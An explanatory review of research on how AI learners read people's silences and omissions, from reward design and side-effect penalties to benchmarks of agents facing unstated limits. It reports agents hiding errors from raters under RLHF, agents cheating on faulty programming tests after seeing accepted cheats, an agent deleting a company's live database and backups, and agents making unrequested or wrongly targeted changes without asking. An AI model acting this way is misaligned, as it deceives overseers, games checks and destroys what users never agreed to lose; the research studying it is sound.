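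In the simulations, lava covered 5% of the new maps, and the cautious robot avoided it much better than a robot that took the stated reward literally. This was true even when the cautious robot had no lava feature and worked from 50 raw sensor readings. It did less well when a classifier had first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, with no category for lava.

The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including what the paper calls "a giant pot of gold". The robot also needs to know which situations the designer had in mind. Alice's robot can tell from her training map. For a mushroom picker's explanation, the obvious equivalent is the two mushrooms on the table, which is a good reason to prefer the narrow assumption. But when an owner says "I like a clear desk", the robot has to guess which desks the owner was thinking of.

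### When leaving something out is the message

Alice left out lava because she never thought of it. Someone who knows the robot is trying to learn may leave something out on purpose. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, describe a person and a robot cooking together. The person wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot believes she wants salad, which does. She can't or won't tell it otherwise. At one point she waits instead of adding spinach.

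A person who wanted salad and knew the robot was unsure would have added the spinach, so when she waits, the robot can infer that she wants soup. Fisac and colleagues call this robot pragmatic, because it interprets her actions as a listener works out what a speaker implies, and they call the person pedagogic, because she considers what the robot will learn. A standard learner assumes she acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. It therefore learns much less from her waiting, since she might be leaving the spinach to the robot.

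They solved the two sides' reasoning together, much as Shafto and colleagues did for teaching, but here the person's goal is the meal, and they teach only as much as helps to get it made. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right recipe out of four.

| How reliably the person picks the best action | Standard robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Low (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Medium (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
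| High (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

These people were simulated, and those who worked with the pragmatic robot reasoned exactly as it assumed. Even two perfect reasoners could misunderstand each other if they followed different conventions. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red button and a blue one. Pressing blue could mean "fetch the blue object", but the opposite rule would work just as well if both sides used it.

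### Which mistake about the teacher costs more?

A learner usually can't tell whether a person is choosing actions to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake about this does more harm. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed, knowing that pavement always is. If grass is allowed, a literal person, who only wants to reach the goal, takes both routes equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it's allowed.

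Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A robot that assumes a literal person puts the chance that grass is forbidden at 2/3, since a literal person would be certain to take the pavement if grass is forbidden and would take it with probability 1/2 if it isn't. A robot that assumes a pedagogic person becomes certain that grass is forbidden. If the person was pedagogic, the first robot is too hesitant, but three such walks would bring it to 8/9. If the person was literal, the second robot may have become certain of something false after a single walk.

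Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. A pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, and a literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. They also assume that a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. Together these give

pedagogic person, pedagogic robot ≥ pedagogic person, literal robot ≥ literal person, literal robot ≥ literal person, pedagogic robot

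So a robot that reads too much into a literal person's behaviour never does better, on average, than one that reads too little into a pedagogic person's. The proof doesn't establish how big the difference is, and the pedagogic robot still ranks highest in it when the person really is pedagogic.

They then tried both robots on routes from an earlier experiment with 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants crossed a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions for the robots to choose between. One group earned points only for their own route. The other group knew that a learner would see their route, and that they would also earn whatever the learner scored afterwards.

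As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot paired with people who weren't teaching did worse than the literal robot paired with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when both were paired with people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic robot had done better in simulations with ideal teachers, so the real teachers must have departed from the model.

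Part of the reason is that people varied. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of those who weren't teaching, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were. When the researchers simulated a group in which 30% of teachers behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But 90% was higher than the literal robot's accuracy in simulation, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

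A more accurate model of teachers does not always lead to better inferences. The researchers gave the pedagogic robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's routes far better than either alone, but the robot's guesses didn't improve. They explain that predicting behaviour and inferring what lies behind it are different tasks. In their small example, three of nine observations are possible under both hypotheses. One model gives the hypotheses equal odds for those three, while another gives two-to-one odds in favour of the hypothesis that was true in two of them. The second model makes better inferences, although it predicts the nine observations less well. To interpret an omission, a learner needs the ratio between two probabilities, and a model can predict most of what teachers do while getting that ratio wrong.

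These results are a good reason to start with a literal reading, which still takes into account what a person left out. The literal robot moved from 1/2 to 2/3 when the person stayed off the grass, giving the omission the weight it would have if nobody were trying to teach. A literal mushroom learner would treat an unmentioned feature as somewhat less likely to matter, and wait for more comparisons before giving it a weight of zero. It would learn more slowly from people like those in the mushroom study, who had a list of the relevant features and instructions to name them.

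### Indifferent or not paying attention

More recent systems use language models to judge which unmentioned features are likely to matter. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and has it mark which of 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. The robot can then either delete the other numbers or keep them and receive a penalty during training whenever one of them changes the score. With the penalty, the robot can still use a number marked irrelevant if the demonstrations strongly support doing so.

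Both versions beat an earlier method when the marking was perfect. With the language model's own marking, deletion did poorly, but the penalty still worked and on average needed 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than the earlier method. When instructions were clear, the model kept every number that mattered, along with some that didn't. When they were vague, such as "Stay away", it dropped about 9% of the numbers that mattered. Using the demonstration to clarify the instruction helped it discard more irrelevant numbers, but it also dropped about 12% of the relevant ones.

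Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, separate two explanations for a feature that a teacher seems to neglect. Suppose someone demonstrates how to carry a coffee cup and passes the laptop at a different distance each time. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In the paper's model, each feature has a weight, for how much the person cares, and an attention level:

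P(demonstration) ∝ exp(sum of attention × weight × feature)

If the teacher pays no attention to a feature, every weight on that feature predicts the same demonstrations, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't show which explanation is right. The robot therefore looks for features that vary widely, uses a language model to discard those that few people would care about, and names the rest when it asks for more demonstrations.

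In a study with 12 people, a robot learned better rewards when it named the neglected feature than when it asked for demonstrations without guidance. The gain was small, and depended on the robot giving extra weight to the named feature in the new demonstrations. People also became less consistent about the features the robot hadn't named. They seem to have concluded from the robot's omission that it already understood everything else.

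A follow-up by the same researchers, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the robot show people two possible movements and ask which they prefer. Before asking, the robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features, starts afresh on poorly taught ones and assumes a weight near zero for those that a language model labels irrelevant. In simulation, this raised the reward after five questions by an average of 13.0% over a standard method.

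When this robot asks someone to concentrate on one feature, it does not treat the answer as evidence about the others. This is the opposite of the mushroom learner's rule, and it avoids the mistake about poison. But the answers then give the robot no information about how to balance the named feature against the rest, and in simulations with one poorly taught feature, performance rose at first and later declined. The language model can also wrongly put a feature that matters in the irrelevant group. The robot then starts out nearly sure that the feature's weight is zero, even though the teacher never suggested that.

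An unmentioned feature can also matter because of what the person did mention. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that revises a robot's list of features after each spoken or typed correction. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds the laptop to the list, widens that entry to all electronics and removes a wooden bowl. The robot then avoids a phone and ignores the bowl, although the user mentioned neither.

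In seven navigation tests scored from 0 to 1, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A system that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense. This works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or surprising ones, so an owner who is fond of the wooden bowl would have to mention it.

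## How do side effects come to look approved?

An owner who is fond of a wooden bowl may not think to mention it until a robot has knocked it off the table. The broken bowl is a side effect, a change the learner causes that isn't part of the task. If the owner says nothing about it, the robot may conclude that bowls don't matter. Approval that a learner infers only from the lack of an objection is called tacit endorsement.

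Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car that doesn't slow down for puddles and splashes people on the pavement. They point out that a side effect is fairly easy to identify if it stops the system from finishing its task. The splashing is harder to identify because the car still arrives on time.

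The car's passengers may never object, because they can't see the pavement. In other cases the teacher could have seen the change but looks too late. An owner who comes home to a clear desk sees the finished task but no sign that papers were ever there.

Teachers also get used to things. If a tidying robot leaves the chairs facing the wall, the owner may turn them back for a few evenings and then stop bothering. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that users may accept a side effect once they learn that it is unavoidable, but that doesn't mean they want it. Suppose the owner notices the chairs every evening, and the chance of a complaint is 80% on the first evening and halves each evening after that. If a replacement robot arrives on the sixth evening and hears no complaints for a year, it should lower a 20% suspicion that the chairs are wrong only to about 19%. If it doesn't know about the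 earlier evenings, it may conclude that the household likes the chairs that way.

### Why unnamed features tend to get worse

This explains why nobody objects to the changes, but not why they would be harmful. A robot that ignores a feature might leave it alone or even improve it by accident. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when such a robot will make things worse instead.

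In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. The robot's reward function includes only some of them. All the features draw on shared resources, such as time or space, so beyond some point the robot can't raise one without lowering another. Each feature also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

Their first theorem is that if the robot keeps improving its score until the world settles into a final state, every unnamed feature ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could raise its score by lowering that feature slightly and using the freed resources on a named feature, so it wouldn't have finished improving.

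Their main example is a system that recommends videos or posts. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of all four. The reward function includes only revenue and engagement quality. The model represents users' limited attention by requiring the squares of the four numbers to sum to at most 100. The table shows one possible path, with made-up starting values and a floor of zero for each feature.

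| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Robot's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A designer who reviewed the system midway would be right to approve of it, since it has made things better overall. But that approval doesn't apply to what the system does next, even though it is moving resources from the unnamed features to the named ones just as before. If the designer says nothing more, the system's score doesn't show that anything has changed.

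The floor of zero limits the damage in this example, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers worse cases. If even one unnamed feature can fall low enough, the true value eventually drops below any level the person might choose, whichever features the reward function names. This requires that trades between features, pushed far enough, lose the person more than they gain, for instance because each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the last or uses up more attention. If the person always valued both sides of a trade equally, the robot could keep trading without doing harm.

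The assumption about shared resources also limits the result to side effects on things that use resources the robot needs for its task. Keeping papers in order takes time that a tidying robot could spend wiping the desk, so a robot whose score depends only on the desk has a reason to neglect the papers. A picture on the wall uses nothing the robot needs, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to disappear. The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops improving its score, so it doesn't cover a robot that stops when the desk is clear.

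One remedy is to have the robot hold every unnamed feature where it was. Any gain in its score is then a real gain, but a large set of features that nobody has listed is difficult to protect. The other remedy is for the person to keep updating the reward function to name whatever they care about most at that point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the outcome if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates. However, their model lets the person see the whole state of the world before each update, and someone who couldn't see that well-being was falling wouldn't know to name it.

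### Raters who see only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people see only part of what the AI did. RLHF trains an AI with a reward model that has learned from people's comparisons, and the standard method assumes that those people saw everything that happened.

In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and a rater sees only a log. After installing the first of two pieces, the agent can stop, try to install the second normally, or try to install it with a command that hides any error messages. If the second installation succeeds, it appears in the log whichever command the agent used. If it fails with the errors hidden, the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after the first piece.

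A rater who sees such a log has to guess what happened. In this example, stopping is worth 0 to the rater, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the rater also dislikes the hiding. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the log hides a failure, the log is worth 0.2 × −6 = −1.2.

| What the agent did | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
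|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the first installation | First installation succeeded | 0 | −1.2 |
| Failed at the second, errors visible | An error | −5 | −5 |
| Failed at the second, errors hidden | First installation succeeded | −6 | −1.2 |

The worst outcome therefore scores better than an open failure, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors. The rater reasoned correctly and never approved of hiding anything, but the training method wrongly treats a judgement about the log as a judgement about everything the agent did.

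Suspicion helps only if it is strong enough. If hiding an error carries an extra penalty of r, the agent learns to hide errors whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r). With r at 1, as in the table, the rater must be more than 83% sure that a log like this one conceals a failure before the agent learns to leave errors visible. Too much suspicion causes a different problem when the second installation is so likely to fail that the agent should stop. A very suspicious rater will mark the agent down for stopping, so the agent will learn to attempt the installation just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

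Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation: the agent makes the rater overestimate its work by more than the best policy would, in a way that earns a better rating. The second, overjustification, is accepting a worse result so that the rater doesn't underestimate the work. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and the policy that scores best under RLHF isn't truly the best, that policy must show at least one of these problems. The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

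The natural remedy is to give the learning method a model of what raters can see and what they believe about the rest. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The agent found the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no number of ratings can show whether the rater minds the difference. The method also needs an accurate model of each rater's beliefs, which is hard to get outside a simulation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the theory of such models. Lang and colleagues also mention the simpler option of inspecting some attempts fully and using the cheaper, partial view for the others.

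### When the learner's own change becomes normal

If people miss side effects, designers can try to penalise change itself. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), the robot's reward at each step becomes

task reward − β × (distance between the world as it is and a baseline)

where β sets how much change matters compared with the task. The idea is that a robot will walk around a vase to avoid a small penalty, but will still break eggs if someone has asked for an omelette.

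Choosing a baseline is difficult. If the baseline is the world as the robot first found it, the robot has a reason to prevent changes that other people want. In one of the paper's simulations, the robot takes a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is instead the world as it would be if the robot had never done anything, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may then put it back to be smashed, since the vase would have smashed without the robot.

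Krakovna and colleagues prefer to compare each action with doing nothing for just that one step, which removes the incentive to undo the rescue. In its simplest form, however, this baseline can treat the robot's own side effects as normal. Suppose the robot puts a vase on the belt. Nothing has broken yet, so the penalty is small. A few steps later, the vase falls off and breaks. It would have fallen even if the robot had done nothing on that step, so the baseline includes the broken vase and the robot isn't penalized for it.

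Their solution is to have the robot predict, before each action, how the world would unfold if it took the action and then did nothing, and compare this with how the world would unfold if it skipped the action. This detects the harm to the vase, but only because the robot can foresee the fall. It wouldn't detect a delayed harm that the robot's model of the world leaves out, such as the owner needing a receipt at the end of the tax year that the robot had recycled.

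Distance from the baseline also needs a definition. A penalty for making the baseline impossible to restore would be just as large for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many situations the robot can no longer bring about. If a room has ten possible arrangements, five of them with the vase intact, breaking the vase puts half of them out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt a related penalty to language-model agents. They relax it after each step without a recorded violation, so it would also relax after a violation that nobody noticed.

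### What an intact vase shows

Penalties on change treat wanted and unwanted changes alike. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, try to tell them apart by looking at what people have already done. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. She has been moving about the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she hadn't cared, she would probably have knocked it over by now. Most likely, she has been avoiding it.

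This argument also relies on something that didn't happen, and it is stronger the more chances there were for it to happen. Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase has a 10% chance of breaking it each day, and a person who does care never breaks it. The probability that the vase is still intact after 30 days is 0.9^30, or about 4%, if Alice doesn't care, and 100% if she does. A robot that started with even odds should now be about 96% sure that she cares.

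Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), does this for every feature at once. For each possible set of preferences, it calculates

P(room as it is now | preferences) = sum of P(past | preferences) over every past that leads to this room

and looks for the preferences that make this probability highest. Preferences about things that take effort stand out, because few other preferences would have produced them. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) uses the example of a house of cards, which a visitor knows not to touch because somebody clearly worked hard on it. A carpet gives much less information, since the room looks the same whether or not Alice walked on it.

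The robot then adds the inferred preferences to its stated reward. Shah and colleagues compared this with three alternatives: following the stated reward alone, penalizing any change to the room's features, and penalizing actions that make situations unreachable, as in Krakovna and colleagues' method. They ran all the tests in small simulated grids.

| Situation | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost situations | RLSP |
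|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train in the way | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, but no instruction | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, instruction mentions train | Succeeds | Depends on size of penalty | Depends on size of penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, instruction doesn't mention train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
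| Vase that Alice would never have passed | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot with a penalty for any change deliberately breaks the toy train, because a broken train stays where it is. The battery tests show more clearly the advantage of inferring preferences. The train stops if it goes ten steps without a new battery, and the robot can't get a battery back once it has used it. Alice started with two batteries. When the robot arrives, only one is left and the train is running. With RLSP, the robot infers that she used a battery to keep the train going, so it uses the other one when the train needs it, even if its instructions mention only the purple door. Both penalties treat using up a battery as damage, so they discourage a side effect that Alice wants.

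In the last test, the robot knows that Alice started in a corner and that her route never went near the vase. She had no opportunity to break it, so the intact vase is almost no evidence of whether she cares about it. RLSP gives the vase a weight near zero, and the robot walks straight through it. The inference is reasonable, but the robot treats a lack of evidence as permission. A robot that planned for the worst case, as in inverse reward design, could have made the same inference and still gone around the vase.

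Oddly, RLSP avoids this vase when it isn't told where Alice started. It then allows for her having started at the purple door, where the shortest route would have gone through the vase. Shah and colleagues see this as a benefit of considering more possible pasts. But Alice started in the corner, so the robot avoids the vase because of a shortcut she never had.

The algorithm also needs a rough estimate of how long Alice has been in the room. If the estimate is too short, the algorithm learns little. If it is too long, the algorithm still learns what not to break, but it underestimates how much she wants apples, because someone who picked only two in all that time can't have wanted them much.

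Repeating the inference after a robot has started work would cause a more serious problem. RLSP assumes that a person, not a robot, made the room the way it is. Suppose the tidying robot has recycled every loose paper for a month, and a replacement then runs the algorithm. The replacement finds a home where papers never pile up and infers that the owner has been working to keep it that way. The first robot's side effect now looks like the owner's preference, and the longer the recycling went on, the stronger the evidence seems. Shah and colleagues avoid this by using only the state in which the robot first arrives. A later robot would need a record of what earlier ones had changed.

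In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) extended the method to simulated robots with far too many possible pasts to list. Their version learns to infer what probably came before the present state. From a single snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on one leg, it could work out how the cheetah got there and imitate the behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that the present state can't replace asking people what they want. If Bob's room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it, it is hard to infer how tidy he would like it to be.

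The inferred preferences usually favour leaving things as they are, so they may also conflict with the instructions. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) says that the robot would ideally ask Alice about such conflicts, but its algorithm just adds the two rewards together.

### Seeing someone else's cheat accepted

A learner can also get its idea of what is normal from other learners. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted"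 in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An automatic check assigned the "accepted" label based only on whether the code passed the visible tests. It couldn't detect whether the code obeyed the rules. An agent that takes the label to mean that cheating is allowed makes the same mistake as a robot that takes praise for the desk as approval of what happened to the papers.

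But the agents may not have inferred approval. No honest solution could pass their test, and the record contained code that did. Vaid varied what agents saw to separate these explanations. The table's figures are for the study's main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Empty team record | 6% |
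| No cheat, but a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it (and nearly always rejected it) | 34% |

The sentence about acceptance is the best evidence against pure imitation, because those agents had no cheat to copy. The audit note is also evidence that approval had an effect, since it didn't change the code shown. Agents often mentioned the acceptance when explaining why they cheated, though Vaid cautions that such explanations can leave out the real causes.

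Approval doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, rejection should have brought cheating down to about the level seen with an empty record, but a third of agents cheated after the reviewer's verdict and two thirds after the audit. In simulated networks of 256 agents, where no work carried an "accepted" label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Seeing a cheat teaches agents how to pass the test, and seeing it accepted makes them much more willing to cheat.

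Even when acceptance leads an agent to cheat, the agent may not believe that cheating is approved. A sentence saying that code is accepted when it passes the tests could persuade an agent that cheating is permitted, or only that passing is what counts. The study doesn't distinguish an agent that thinks the rule no longer applies from one that knows it does and expects to get away with breaking it. Not every model responded this way. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test in all of them. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, so other kinds of work might produce different results.

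Warnings also had less effect when an earlier cheat had been accepted. After an honest teammate posted a warning about the faulty test and the rule, 82% of agents still cheated if the cheat in the record was marked as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label. When the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%.

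## What do AI agents do with limits nobody stated?

The agents in Vaid's experiments cheated even though their instructions forbade it. But most requests come with few rules or none, because people expect whoever does a job to know its limits. An AI agent with access to someone's files or email therefore has to work out how to do the task and what else it may read or change.

A robot clearing a desk must put the books somewhere. If the owner didn't say where, the robot is missing a detail and can reasonably choose the shelf. But it doesn't have to throw any papers away to clear the desk, so if it recycles them because nobody told it not to, it is assuming permission it wasn't given.

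When an owner asks a robot to clear a desk without saying where things go, that silence is better evidence that the books can go on the shelf than that the papers can go in the recycling. Anyone who asks for a clear desk knows that the books have to go somewhere, so an owner who wanted them in an unusual place would probably have said so. But the owner may never have imagined that the robot would throw papers away, just as the engineer in the inverse reward design example never thought of lava.

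Some requests don't make clear what the owner means or what the owner permits. If an owner tells a robot to "throw out the old magazine" and there are two old magazines, the robot doesn't know which one the owner means. If it guesses wrong, it throws out something the owner never agreed to lose.

### Guessing the details

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models fill in what a developer leaves out. They collected 60 requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. A travel assistant, for example, should warn people about the weather where that matters. The researchers wrote prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) that stated some of these requirements and omitted others, and checked whether the models' replies met the requirements.

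In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was highest for format requirements, such as starting with a summary (70.7%), and lowest for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as the weather warning (22.9%). Conditional requirements are also easy for a developer to forget.

A developer who sees a model doing something unprompted may not ask for it, but the next version may behave differently. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. For instance, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write replies that readers could skim.

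Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem either. When a prompt contained one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. When it contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama 3.3, a smaller open model, met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but the models also neglected ones that didn't, such as using analogies. A program that searched for the requirements most worth stating made Llama's prompts more than 40% shorter and raised the share of all requirements met by an average of 3.8%.

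These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better. But developers can't list a requirement they haven't thought of. The study also covered only written replies, where a bad guess makes the answer worse but doesn't delete or send anything.

### Learning the details from past behaviour

Common sense can't supply details that vary from person to person, such as whether someone keeps eggs in the fridge. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Inferring the Unspoken* whether models could learn these details from a person's past behaviour. They defined 290 preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it, for simulated homes and other buildings. The model received three records of the person's behaviour, with no label showing which preference mattered, and then a vague instruction like "Prepare an apple" in a new setting.

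In the 2026 version, GPT-5.5 named the right preference 85% of the time with the three records and 50% without them. The records helped only a little with preferences about things like where food belongs (92% with them, 82% without), since common sense often gives the right answer. They helped much more with preferences about the order of tasks (78% with them, 19% without). GPT-5.5 worked from written logs of every action. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to watch videos instead, was right only 58% of the time with the records and 23% without.

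Models did better when they stated the preference before planning. For preferences about handling and storage, where a correct plan had about 16 actions, GPT-5.5's plans needed an average of 6.1 corrections when it planned directly from the records and 2.4 when it stated the preference first. When the researchers told it the preference, the average fell to 0.1, so the main difficulty was working out what the person wanted.

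Past behaviour is weaker evidence of permission than of preference. An owner who recycles her own letters after reading them has shown that she doesn't keep old letters. But she looked at each one before deciding, and she hasn't agreed to let anyone else decide. The preferences in this benchmark all concern how to carry out a task, so the results don't show whether models can tell a preference from permission.

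### Limits that an agent could have discovered

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents in 205 scenarios on a simulated iPhone. In each scenario, the agent received a simple request with unstated requirements that it could discover by looking around the phone. It passed only if it met every requirement on a checklist. One language model simulated the phone and another marked the results.

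Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence*, the benchmark's website, describes a user who wants to delete old interview recordings to free up space. The user's policy requires keeping recordings for 90 days. Four of the six are older than that, but the user still needs two of those four for unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Gemini 3 Flash checked the app and deleted only the other two old recordings. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 went by date and deleted all four.

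Of the 16 models in the original study, GPT-5.2 Pro did best, passing 48.3% of scenarios. Labelbox later added more models, and Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead with 53.2%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, passed 45.9%, and GPT-5.4 Pro passed 43.9%. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly 7 points, so these differences may be due to chance, but they don't suggest steady progress. The results don't cover models released in the second half of 2026.

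The pass rates don't measure how often agents fail at ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. Agents also couldn't ask the user anything, so an agent in doubt had to investigate, guess or leave the job undone. In the 156 partial failures the researchers studied, agents often acted without first looking for relevant information.

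Some scenarios in the benchmark also require the agent to do more than the user asked. In one, the user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can each wear one and listen to a podcast. To pass, the agent must also switch the phone to mono sound and centre the left-right balance, which the user had set towards the right. The agent can reasonably infer the need for mono sound, because otherwise each listener would hear only half of a stereo recording. It is less clear that the agent should centre the balance, since a user with poor hearing in one ear might have chosen that setting on purpose.

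### Changes nobody requested

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) judges unrequested changes more strictly. It gives agents 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the request authorises, and any other change counts as overstepping, except marking an email as read while dealing with it. In one task, a user asks for a reply to a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models sent the reply and also added a comment to an internal ticket about the same problem.

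Agents overstepped in 15.2% of all runs, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. In half of the cases where they overstepped, people outside the organisation could see the change. The paper also reports that agents overstepped in 12.8% of successful runs, but this figure counts every run on ambiguous tasks as successful, because the right response was to ask a question and there was no result to check. On the other tasks, agents overstepped in 4.1% of successful runs.

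Ambiguous requests caused the most trouble. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. Every agent had instructions to ask a question if a request was ambiguous, but agents changed something without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. They either missed the ambiguity or noticed it and guessed.

People could disagree about whether the extra ticket comment was a mistake, since some employers would welcome it. To check which changes people find acceptable, the researchers had three volunteers judge 106 changes without seeing how the benchmark had classified them. The volunteers reached a clear majority on 78, and their judgment matched the benchmark's on 72 of those. In the other six, they accepted a change that the benchmark had flagged. They reached no clear majority on the remaining 28, so even people can't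 always tell where a request's limits lie.

### Guessing the target

Mistakes can be more serious when agents manage software and servers. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company whose system was relied on by car-rental businesses. An agent was reportedly working on a test version of the system when it deleted the company's live database and its backups. The user meant the agent to stay within the test version, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit.

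Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench from 69 families of such tasks, including deleting old branches of code and silencing alerts. They wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how far a mistake could spread. The correct action was the same in all 32. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or did something broader than necessary.

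Five combinations of model and agent software overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted. The table compares requests that named the exact target with the vaguest requests, such as "the old one" when several things fit.

| | Exact target | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Of those, did only the right thing | 67.9% | 8.6% |
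| Of those, changed a wrong target | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Of those, did something too broad | 31.4% | 87.0% |

The 8.6% isn't surprising, because an agent that guesses among several candidates will usually be wrong. The more worrying result is that agents still acted in 59.5% of those runs. They also acted almost as often when a mistake could have spread through a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%).

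Agents could stop and ask a question, but how often they did depended on the model and the agent software. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of runs and DeepSeek v4 in under 2%. Codex 5.1 mini asked in 31.8% of runs with OpenAI's agent software but in only 10.5% with OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's software may make asking a more obvious option. Several of these models were smaller, cheaper versions, so the most capable models might do better.

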